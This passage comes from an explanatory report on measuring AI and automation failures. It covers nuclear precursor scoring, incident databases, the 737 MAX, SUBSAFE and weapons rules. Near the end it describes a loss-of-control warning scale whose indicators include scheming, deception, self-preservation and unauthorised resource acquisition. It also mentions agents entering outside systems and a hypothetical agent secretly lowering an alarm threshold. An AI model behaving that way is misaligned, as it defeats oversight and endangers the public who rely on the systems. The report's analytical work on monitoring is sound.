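The match in the first row is encouraging but partly luck, since an expected total of 1 would also be consistent with zero or two accidents. Two events account for 0.7 of that total. At Browns Ferry in 1975, an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled safety systems. At Rancho Seco in 1978, faulty instruments wrongly indicated that a steam generator had enough water, so operators were slow to add more and it boiled dry. The NRC also calculated these scores after Three Mile Island, so they are not predictions of it.

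The list does contain events that could have served as warnings. In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. That event scores only about 1 in 1,000, so even a good precursor can look weak on its own.

The estimated risk of severe core damage fell sharply after the accident. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that the first study examined about 19,400 reports, found 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated one case of severe core damage about every 430 years of reactor operation. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate was one about every 6,000 years. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems and added protection, but warns against inferring an overall trend from the programme's reports because its methods and selection rules kept changing. The NRC thinks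 the early studies probably missed some precursors and may have overstated the risk of others.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024 and 74 for the decade, the lowest ten-year total so far. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the decade's risk, so the number of precursors alone would have been a poor measure of the danger.

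### Could anyone score AI failures this way?

During an exercise in 2025, US Navy boats stopped responding to commands and shut down, and a crewed vessel could have hit one of them. To score the event by the chance of such a collision, an analyst would need three probabilities: that another vessel was on a collision course, that operators failed to regain control in time, and that the other crew failed to steer away. If these were 1 in 10, 1 in 5 and 1 in 20, the score would be 1 in 1,000. If each were three times as high, it would be 27 in 1,000. Nobody has published any of the three, so the public can't tell which score is closer to the truth.

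The most basic thing missing is a complete record of failures. Nuclear plants have permanent NRC inspectors on site and face severe penalties for not reporting failures, so Sattison calls their compliance with reporting rules "virtually absolute". Armies have no such duty to tell the public when a drone hits the wrong target.

Analysts would also need to know how many systems are in use and how often they are used. *Precursor Safety Data Publications*, from the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics, shows that this is possible in another industry. The bureau collects reports of equipment failures on offshore oil and gas rigs and also publishes estimates of how many components those rigs have. Power and water companies would need to publish a similar count of the trained software they use.

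The safeguards' failure rates also matter, including those of the people involved. The Duane Arnold analysis put the chance that operators would fail to bypass a clogged strainer at 1 in 1,000. Laboratory results on automation bias can't give a failure rate for real staff, but a water company could measure one by inserting false recommendations into training exercises and counting how many its operators miss.

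The AI's own failure rate is harder to estimate, because it varies with the conditions and can change with every software update. Emergency generators change slowly, so data from many plants over many years still apply to them, whereas failure rates for a trained network may be out of date by the time anyone has collected enough examples.

Finally, analysts would need a list of the ways an accident could develop. The nuclear programme started with four types of initial event, such as a loss of outside power, and traced what could follow from each. Even so, in 1990 it scored 28 precursors and set aside 53 other potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them. An AI agent that lowers an alarm threshold to save money might not appear on any list. Sattison treats such gaps as useful, since an important event that does not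 fit the model suggests the model is incomplete.

Gaps in the data are smallest for equipment with a narrow job and good records. A water treatment plant could already estimate the risk from a wrong chlorine dose, because it knows how often it doses, how often its independent sensors fail and how long the water takes to reach customers. An army could do much the same for its drones, but would probably keep the results secret.

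### Do small accidents predict large ones?

A much simpler method is to count minor accidents and multiply by a fixed ratio to estimate the number of serious ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers, proposed in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention* that for every accident causing a major injury, there are 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle. If the ratio held for drones, an army that recorded 600 harmless failures could expect two serious ones, and preventing the harmless failures would prevent the serious ones too.

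The nuclear scores don't follow a fixed ratio. They measure how close an event came to core damage rather than how much harm it did, but they should still form a similar triangle if serious events were a constant share of the total. The table uses Sattison's figures for three years.

| Score | 1984 | 1991 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or higher | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 13 | 2 |
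| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Only 1996 fits Heinrich's triangle, in which minor events outnumber serious ones. Changes in screening may explain part of the difference between 1996 and the other years, since analysts can't count minor events that screening excluded. Heinrich's method has the same problem, because minor accidents are the ones people are most likely to leave out.

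Rates of minor and severe accidents can also move in opposite directions. In 2025, minor collisions among vehicles monitored by Lytx rose 5 percent while severe crashes per mile fell 4 percent (*Lytx report shows crash severity easing, but minor collisions on the rise*). Lytx sells fleet safety technology, and the causes can't be inferred from a single year's change. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen's *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (1998) found a similar pattern over a longer period in Finnish construction, where deaths tended to be lower when the rate of other accidents was higher.

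One explanation is that minor and severe accidents often have different causes. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had relied too heavily on its injury rate as a sign of safety. That rate mostly reflects everyday accidents such as slips and falls. A company can reduce these with better boots and handrails while its pressure equipment gets more dangerous.

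The safety consultant Fred Manuele has also criticised Heinrich's evidence, noting that the original accident records are no longer available to check. Heinrich's 330 accidents were, however, supposed to be similar ones. A worker who slips on the same wet step 330 times may well get only a bruise most times and break a hip once. It is a mistake to add up slips, fires and valve failures and use the total to predict an explosion.

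The same mistake is easy to make with drones. A drone that loses its target may crash in a field, while one that switches to a similar object may hit a bus. Engineers could reduce the crashes by making the tracker accept weaker matches, but the drone might then switch targets more often. If so, the army would count fewer failures even though the risk to bystanders had risen.

Minor failures are a useful warning of severe ones when they have the same mechanism. For example, counting how often Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft before 2003 would have been much more useful than counting every fault on the battery.

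### What makes a failure informative

A single failure can be almost conclusive when its mechanism is known. Once investigators understood the fault in the Patriot's clock, they did not need a second disaster to know that other batteries with the same software were at risk. They could also tell that the warning didn't apply to batteries whose crews restarted them often. The crash in Zaporizhzhia is unexplained, so other drone operators have nothing specific to check.

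If the mechanism is unknown, the number of uses matters more. If there is one wrong attack in 300 missions, the same reasoning as the rule of three gives a failure rate that could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 1.6 percent, nearly a hundredfold range. One wrong attack in 10,000 missions would imply a far lower rate, but if the number of missions is unknown, the rate can hardly be estimated at all. For Ukraine's Hornet drones, the number of launches has been reported, but not how many hit something they shouldn't have.

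Repeated failures are most informative when the systems are independent. Ten crashes by drones with identical software may all result from one flaw, so they are weak evidence about drones with different software. The Patriot crew at Dhahran, the grid operators in Ohio and the sailors on the USS Gettysburg had different equipment, suppliers and training, but none of them knew that something they relied on had stopped working properly. This is fairly good evidence of a general problem with how people supervise automatic equipment. It would be better evidence if someone had picked the cases at random, because anyone who searches through enough accidents will find three with something in common.

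Predicting a specific event guards against that kind of selection. Suppose ten different events would each strike people as a warning about AI, and each has a 10 percent chance of happening this year for unrelated reasons. The chance that at least one happens is 65 percent, so an apparent warning is likely even if AI is safe. If someone names one of the ten in advance, that event has only a 10 percent chance of happening by coincidence.

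Mary Cummings has predicted that AI weapons will have reliability problems like those of self-driving cars. The prediction would be easier to test if she or anyone else named a weapon, a type of error and a rate, such as false detections on more than 1 percent of flights over towns. An army would then have to publish enough of its flight records for others to check the prediction.

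## Who records these failures, and can the records be trusted?

Researchers collect news reports about AI, armed forces investigate their own accidents, and specialists examine plane crashes and blackouts. Each group defines failure differently, so their numbers can't be meaningfully added together. Nobody publishes a list of every flight by an AI-guided drone, or of the flights that went wrong.

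### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, accepts reports from anyone. Most are news articles about events in which AI allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Editors review the reports and group those about the same event. The database's own study of AI journalism acknowledges that its counts are incomplete and that it lacks information on costs and how people responded.

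The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, uses software for most of this work. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies each article separately and gives the event the most common label. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the organisation does not independently verify the articles. It also gives two different figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor finds each day, 10 and 30.

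The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. It recognises four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

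A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) adds more severe grades, up to an "AI disaster".

Almost any new weapon could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's *U.S. Air Force Begins Ground Testing of AI-Powered YFQ-42A Stealth Combat Drone* (2025) concerns an aircraft that had not yet flown. The OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026) describes a test in which nothing went wrong. The monitor's hazard count therefore includes events that were not near misses, let alone precursors in the nuclear regulators' sense.

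### One set of failures, two labels

The monitor has trouble classifying even events that clearly happened. The OECD's main entry on Anduril's failed drones and boats lists 31 articles. The software labelled 23 of them incidents and seven hazards, and treated the remaining one as background, so the whole entry became an incident.

Some of the disagreement is over what looks like the same article. Three outlets carried a story under the same headline, apparently a Reuters exclusive. The software labelled it an incident in two of them, counting the crashed drones as damaged property, and a hazard in the third, on the grounds that "no direct harm has occurred". Either label is defensible because the definition includes harm to property but does not mention damage to the AI system itself. The OECD could settle this by adding a sentence to its rules on whether such damage counts.

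The OECD labelled a later entry, *AI Weapons Malfunctions and Escalation Risks at Anduril*, a hazard because no harm had been reported. Yet the entry's summary mentions the interceptor that caused a fire. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later ones are likely to become separate events, which may have happened here. Anyone counting entries would count some failures twice, once in each category.

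Majority voting makes the label more stable when there are many articles. Suppose the software labels each article about a real incident correctly 75 percent of the time, and that its errors are independent. With 31 articles, the majority will almost always be right. With three, it will be wrong about 16 percent of the time, and with only one, 25 percent. The labels are therefore least reliable for events that few journalists covered. The published method uses OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models might be more consistent, but their labels would still depend on a guess about whether a wrecked drone counts as harm.

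The OECD's entry on Zaporizhzhia has a more serious problem. The operators had selected a gas station as the target, and the drone hit an apartment building before reaching it. But according to the entry's software-written summary, the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". A researcher who relied on the summary would record a successful attack instead of a crash.

### What never reaches a database

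The Zaporizhzhia entry dates from 24 August, seven weeks after the strike, when the New York Times reported that the drone had no pilot. Local outlets had reported the deaths on the day of the strike, but described it as an ordinary drone attack. If the drone's computer had burned, the strike would probably never have entered a database of AI failures.

Other failures stay hidden because armies keep them secret or companies don't mention them. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that press reports probably cover only a small subset of incidents. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) considers how outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control. It rates incident databases as easy to use but of only medium value, because much of the best evidence is in companies' internal logs.

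Even a company under intense public pressure can take weeks to explain a failure. L3Harris, which runs the network behind the November ground stop, first said that it took the disruption "seriously" and described its progress in replacing copper lines. It did not blame incompatible routers until 17 days after the ground stop, on the eve of a congressional hearing (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). According to Hindustan Times, officials had already grown frustrated on a call with the company because they felt they were not getting straight answers. A supplier whose software disrupted one water plant for an afternoon would face far less pressure to explain the failure.

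Journalists also prefer some failures to others. They report on a drone that kills people but not on a pump controller that wastes electricity, even if a thousand plants have the same fault. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) makes a reasonable case for using the press anyway, because news coverage describes how AI affects people, which technical tests tend to miss. But changes in coverage are hard to interpret. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some get a growing share of coverage while others get less. A theme's share could fall because engineers fixed the problem or because editors lost interest.

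Finally, neither database records how often people use the systems in it. The OECD describes an exponential increase in AI incidents, but incidents have stayed at a roughly stable share of all the AI news its monitor detects. The increase may therefore largely reflect the growing amount of AI to report on.

### Investigators with better evidence

Official investigators can examine wreckage, demand data and interview witnesses. They also investigate automatic systems that contain no AI, such as the Patriot and the alarm software in Ohio.

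The American armed services have safety centres that collect accident reports. Their investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, which encourages people to admit mistakes but keeps much of what they say from the public. Separate inquiries, such as the Navy's into the USS Gettysburg, sometimes become public. The services grade accidents by injuries and cost. The loss of a crewed aircraft automatically counts as a top-grade accident, but the loss of a small drone does not. The rules do not count losses to enemy action as accidents, so a drone that crashes because of jamming may not appear in the figures.

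In civil aviation, the US National Transportation Safety Board counts an event as an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft suffers substantial damage. The November ground stop met none of these conditions. But aviation authorities know roughly how many hours aircraft fly, so they can publish accident rates as well as totals.

Grid investigators use recorded voltages and switching times, and also study events that did little harm, such as the disconnection of the Virginia data centres. But they depend on equipment owners for some of their data, and in Spain they could not explain most of the early disconnections.

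| Record | What it counts | Who checks it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Editors | Failures that nobody makes public |
| OECD monitor | Actual or plausible harm involving AI | Software | The same, plus later corrections |
| US military safety centres | Accidents, graded by injury and cost | Military investigators | Combat losses; many findings are confidential |
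| US air accident investigators | Deaths, serious injuries and substantial damage, plus some lesser incidents | An independent agency | Disruption that damages no aircraft |
| Grid investigators | Large disturbances and some near misses | Engineers with operating data | Small faults within one company |

### The drone that killed nobody

The press has also reported a failure that never happened. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which a drone had orders to destroy missile sites and killed its operator for getting in the way. The confusion began when the society published his remarks in a blog post, according to The Guardian's *US colonel retracts comments on simulated drone attack 'thought experiment'* (2023).

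The Air Force denied on 2 June running any such simulation (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible (PC Gamer, *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*).

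The correction did not reach every version of the story. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* (2023) includes the denial in its text but still has the original headline. TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* was online in May 2026 with a headline that reported an imaginary death as real. An undated item from the Belarusian broadcaster CTV.BY presents the simulation as fact, citing a Russian news agency that cited The Guardian.

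Undark notes that reporters were among those who believed the story. One reason may be that it matched what critics of autonomous weapons already feared, as War on the Rocks observed. A thought experiment is not evidence of how often real drones turn on their operators, because its author decides how it ends. People who became more worried because they thought the simulation had happened no longer have that reason for concern, though they may have other good ones.

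### Blaming an AI tool for the ground stop

The rumour about the November ground stop was more reasonable, because three days earlier the FAA had expanded SMART, its $875 million AI tool for planning air traffic, nationwide. On the day of the stop, Tangermann (2026) asked in *Entire US Airspace Shut Down* whether the timing was a coincidence. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin initially told a reporter, "We're looking at that."

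The tool's maker, Air Space Intelligence, quickly denied any connection, and the FAA ruled it out that evening (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). The maker's denial is weak evidence, because a company would probably deny involvement at first whether or not its product was to blame.

The way people use the tool is better evidence. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) explains that staff at one site near Washington use SMART to analyse flight schedules, weather and other data. They send recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them on to controllers. A bad recommendation could delay flights, but it would not flood a telecommunications network. Later evidence also pointed to the routers, and L3Harris didn't blame somebody else's AI even though it would have benefited from doing so.

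The timing was weaker evidence than it looked. If the FAA makes 12 notable technology changes a year (an invented figure), a failure on a random day has about a one in ten chance of coming within three days after one. People were still right to suspect a recent change, because a technician had been installing a router that afternoon.

The first official explanation was incomplete too. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed old routers and "1980s little copper lines" (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*). A copper line did carry the flood, but the failed installation had triggered it. Duffy's department also had an interest in blaming old equipment, because it was asking Congress for money to replace that equipment. FedScoop reported that officials quickly cited the ground stop as an example of why they needed the money.

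The FAA's administrator explained the failed installation to Congress 18 days after the ground stop. An OECD database entry would have stopped gathering articles two weeks earlier. The database's software also writes an event's summary when it first adds the event, so an entry can include an early suspicion about the cause but leave out the later explanation.

The rumour was false, but SMART may still have problems. In October, House Democrats had asked Congress's audit office to examine it, complaining that frontline staff had little say in its development and had received limited training. If a traffic manager accepted a bad recommendation from SMART, the official record might show only a delay and a human decision.

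### Who has to report a failure

Reporting laws could fill some of these gaps. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 if someone has died and two if it has disrupted critical infrastructure.

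The word "irreversible" could exclude many failures. Most customers in Spain had power again within about a day, so a company might argue that a similar blackout caused by AI would not qualify. The OECD's definition has no such condition.

The duty will also have little effect for now. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

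American reporting rules for utilities mostly depend on what happened, not on whether AI was involved. Utilities must tell the Department of Energy about major disturbances, such as a loss of power to at least 50,000 customers for an hour. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours, but only once the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has put detailed rules into effect. CISA missed its 2025 deadline for writing them.

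An AI agent that lowered an alarm threshold at a waterworks without telling anyone would probably fall outside all of these rules, because nobody would have lost service, no intruder would have broken in, and no harm would have happened yet.

No treaty requires a state to report that an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons are lawful, but they don't have to publish the reviews or disclose later accidents.

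### A warning scale for AI

Some researchers want to use incident reports to judge how close AI is to escaping human control. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a scale with five warning levels above normal operation. The institute's paper *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts decide in advance which signs to watch for, then record when the signs appear.

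The scale has seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a system's behaviour. The level depends mainly on where and how often these appear.

| Level | What analysts have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
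| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm on a large scale |

The scale covers only some of the failures in weapons and infrastructure. A drone hitting a wall or an alarm system freezing would change the level only if investigators found one of the seven indicators behind the failure. Like the databases, the scale does not account for how many systems are in use.

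Some real events don't fit the levels well. The AI agents that entered outside organisations' systems in 2026 were being tested, which suggests Level 1, but they entered real systems, which suggests Level 2 or higher. The institute writes that all seven indicators have appeared in deployed systems as well as in research, so by its own definitions the world should be at least at Level 2.

The institute reports no test of the scale. Its two tabletop exercises examined how well people understood a loss of control, not whether the levels give useful warning. Bollinger and colleagues could not check their detection methods against a real loss of control either, because nobody has confirmed one. The nuclear regulators, by contrast, could compare their scores with Three Mile Island.

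Two teams could run a simpler test now by independently grading the same 50 past incidents and comparing their answers. If their grades often differed, as the OECD software's did over Anduril, a change in the level might reflect only who did the grading.

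## Why are first failures ignored, and what have governments required?

A warning level is useful only if somebody acts on it. In December 2018 the FAA had a more precise warning, an estimate of how many Boeing 737 MAX airliners would crash if nobody changed their software. The agency let them keep flying, and another one crashed three months later.

### A control system with one sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to lift its nose. To counter this, Boeing added an automatic control system called MCAS, which uses no machine learning. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down in level flight, and again after the pilots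 had raised it. An alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors' readings differed did not work on most of the fleet.

Boeing counted on pilots to step in if MCAS failed, but did not tell them it existed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes an early sign that this was unsafe. In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation, while FAA guidance allowed four. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but could find no record of having told the FAA.

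On 28 October 2018 a sensor fault on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia set off MCAS. The crew switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely, but did not record in the maintenance log that they had switched it off. The next morning the same aircraft took off with a different crew and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people.

### An estimate of 15 crashes

The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency directive reminding pilots how to stop the tail from moving when it shouldn't, according to FlightGlobal. On 3 December the agency estimated that there would be 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths if Boeing never fixed MCAS, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The agency assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation, that the fleet would have 4,800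 aircraft and a life of 30 years, and that each crash would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground.

The committee's staff describe this as one crash every two years, but that is an average for a full fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years. That is 144,000 aircraft-years, with about one crash in every 9,350. Fewer than 400 aircraft were flying by March 2019, and the FAA expected a software fix by July 2019, so the chance of a crash before then is more relevant to its decision. If 400 aircraft flew for the eight months until the fix, that chance would be about 3 percent.

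That figure depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. The table changes only that assumption.

| Pilots who fail to respond correctly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 20 | 77 | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 25% |
| 1 in 4 | 385 | 51% |

The FAA did not have Boeing's simulator result, which suggested that 1 in 100 was optimistic, but it knew how little the MAX had flown. Assuming deliveries rose steadily, the fleet had accumulated only about 170 aircraft-years before the first crash. One crash is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and the directive probably made pilots better prepared. Even so, the directive would have had to cut the risk more than fiftyfold to match the FAA's estimate. An independent review later recommended changes to the FAA's method, which The Columbian describes as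 using subjective judgements in place of data.

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the second crash, defended the decision not to ground the aircraft. He said the agency had believed its directive was enough, according to Aerospace America. He told Congress that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash, but later acknowledged in written answers that it had known a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. In February 2019 the FAA's safety chief, Ali Bahrami, described the first crash to two congressmen as a "one-off".

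On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The pilots had switched off the tail motor, as the directive instructed, but could not move the tail by hand and apparently switched the motor back on. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAXs since the first crash. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days.

### How a warning loses its force

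The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents, including the 1966 collapse of a coal-waste tip onto a school in Aberfan, Wales. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he called the time before a disaster its "incubation period", when events that contradict people's beliefs about a danger accumulate but nobody notices them or understands what they mean. Often the information is spread among several people, none of whom has all of it.

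This describes the MAX well up to the first crash. Boeing knew about the slow test pilot, and a Lion Air crew knew how they had saved their aircraft the day before the crash. It fits the following months less well, because by then the FAA had connected MCAS to the crash, but information still did not spread far within the agency. Bahrami told the committee's staff that he was unfamiliar with the details of the December estimate, and the FAA would not say which senior officials had known about it.

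In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how people can know about a problem and stop worrying about it. She studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, although the design did not allow for such damage. But each shuttle returned safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". She found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules.

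Vaughan's idea that people get used to harmless faults fits the Patriot better than the MAX. The Patriot's radar had harmlessly locked onto friendly aircraft before 2003, while the MAX had no long series of harmless MCAS faults. Her point about rules does apply to the MAX. Officials who check only for violations will miss a danger that the rules permit, and when Boeing and the FAA each reviewed MCAS after the first crash, neither found a violation of the regulations.

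Both theories come from studying disasters, so they can't show how often an ignored warning turns out to be harmless. Regulators deal with many faults that never cause a second accident, and nobody holds an inquiry into those. The case against the FAA rests on more than hindsight, because the agency's analysis depended on a doubtful assumption that it could have tested in a simulator.

The FAA and the US Army had both found a fault and expected a permanent fix, but underestimated the danger before it arrived. The Army's Patriot correction reached Dhahran a day late.

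### An organisation that did learn

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises research on high-reliability organisations, including nuclear plants and aircraft carriers. These organisations study near misses closely and treat a quiet period as a reason to look harder for flaws. They consider several explanations for the same event and always have a few people watching the whole operation. Teams practise responding to surprises. Anyone can halt work, and news of a problem spreads widely instead of following one reporting line.

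Dietterich, citing Paul Scharre, writes that the US Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes shot down an airliner. They evidently did not take hold everywhere, given the failures on the Gettysburg in 2024.

The Navy's submarine safety programme has a better record. In April 1963 USS Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst and let in water. Ice then seems to have blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface. The shipyard had tested some of the joints and found about one in seven below standard, but had not tested the rest.

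The Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme within months of the loss of the submarine Thresher. It deals only with keeping water out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Shipyards must keep written evidence, such as test results, that every part involved meets its specification. Independent auditors check the work, and the officials who set the safety standards do not answer to those responsible for cost and schedule. Staff also learn about the Thresher in regular training.

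The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. Submarines have improved in other ways too, so 1945 to 1963 is a fairer baseline. The Navy lost three submarines outside combat in those years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now, so the drop to one is unlikely to be luck.

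SUBSAFE still depends on honest evidence. A metallurgist at one supplier falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls for about three decades, until 2017. The method would also be hard to copy for AI, because although an inspector can measure whether a weld meets its specification, no measurement can show that a trained network will recognise every truck.

### American rules for autonomous weapons

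US directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and new tests after significant changes. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if the need is urgent.

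These rules might have prevented the deaths at Dhahran, if testers had left a Patriot running for several days. The engineer who wanted an altitude indicator on Aegis ships could have cited the rule about controls. But testing alone would not have saved the British Tornado's crew in 2003, because the Army had not acted on what testers found. The main drawback of the rules is delay, and troops may die waiting for a new defence.

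The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks. It is also uncertain whether the commander would be responsible if the drones hit the wrong vehicle.

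*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Its other decisions this year favour speed. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April suggests that American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" because of the pace of war and rivals' progress in AI. It also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for ethical guidelines but does not supply them. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times (*Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

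Hegseth also signed a memo that month to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews should take no more than 10 days. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

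Delay is a risk, as Dhahran showed. But the limit on repeat reviews is safe only if officials notice when conditions have changed. A drone defence that passed its review at a remote desert base might be dangerous beside a busy airport, even with the same equipment and purpose. Officials would need to treat the move as a material change.

### The talks in Geneva

International rules have moved more slowly. In September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a report on autonomous weapons, which Løvold (2026) calls heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group's 2025 draft text included limits on the targets, area and duration of an attack.

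The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. According to Løvold, who favours a treaty, the majority gave way on the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

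On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. A group of experts will write it and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. In Geneva, its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to any negotiations. The United States has also preferred non-binding measures. In a 2018 paper for the same convention, it argued that autonomy could protect civilians, for example by making weapons more accurate or able to deactivate themselves.

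The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest, according to Anews. The committee said the conference had missed an opportunity. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Many of them doubt that existing law is enough, because it assumes that a person judges each attack and can be held responsible for it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more positive about the result and said a binding agreement was still possible.

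A ban on unpredictable weapons might have covered the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia, if Russia had joined and obeyed it. But Russia may not have obeyed it, since it attacked gas stations despite existing law. A ban would have done less to prevent the Patriot and Aegis accidents, because the proposals mostly allow supervised defensive weapons.

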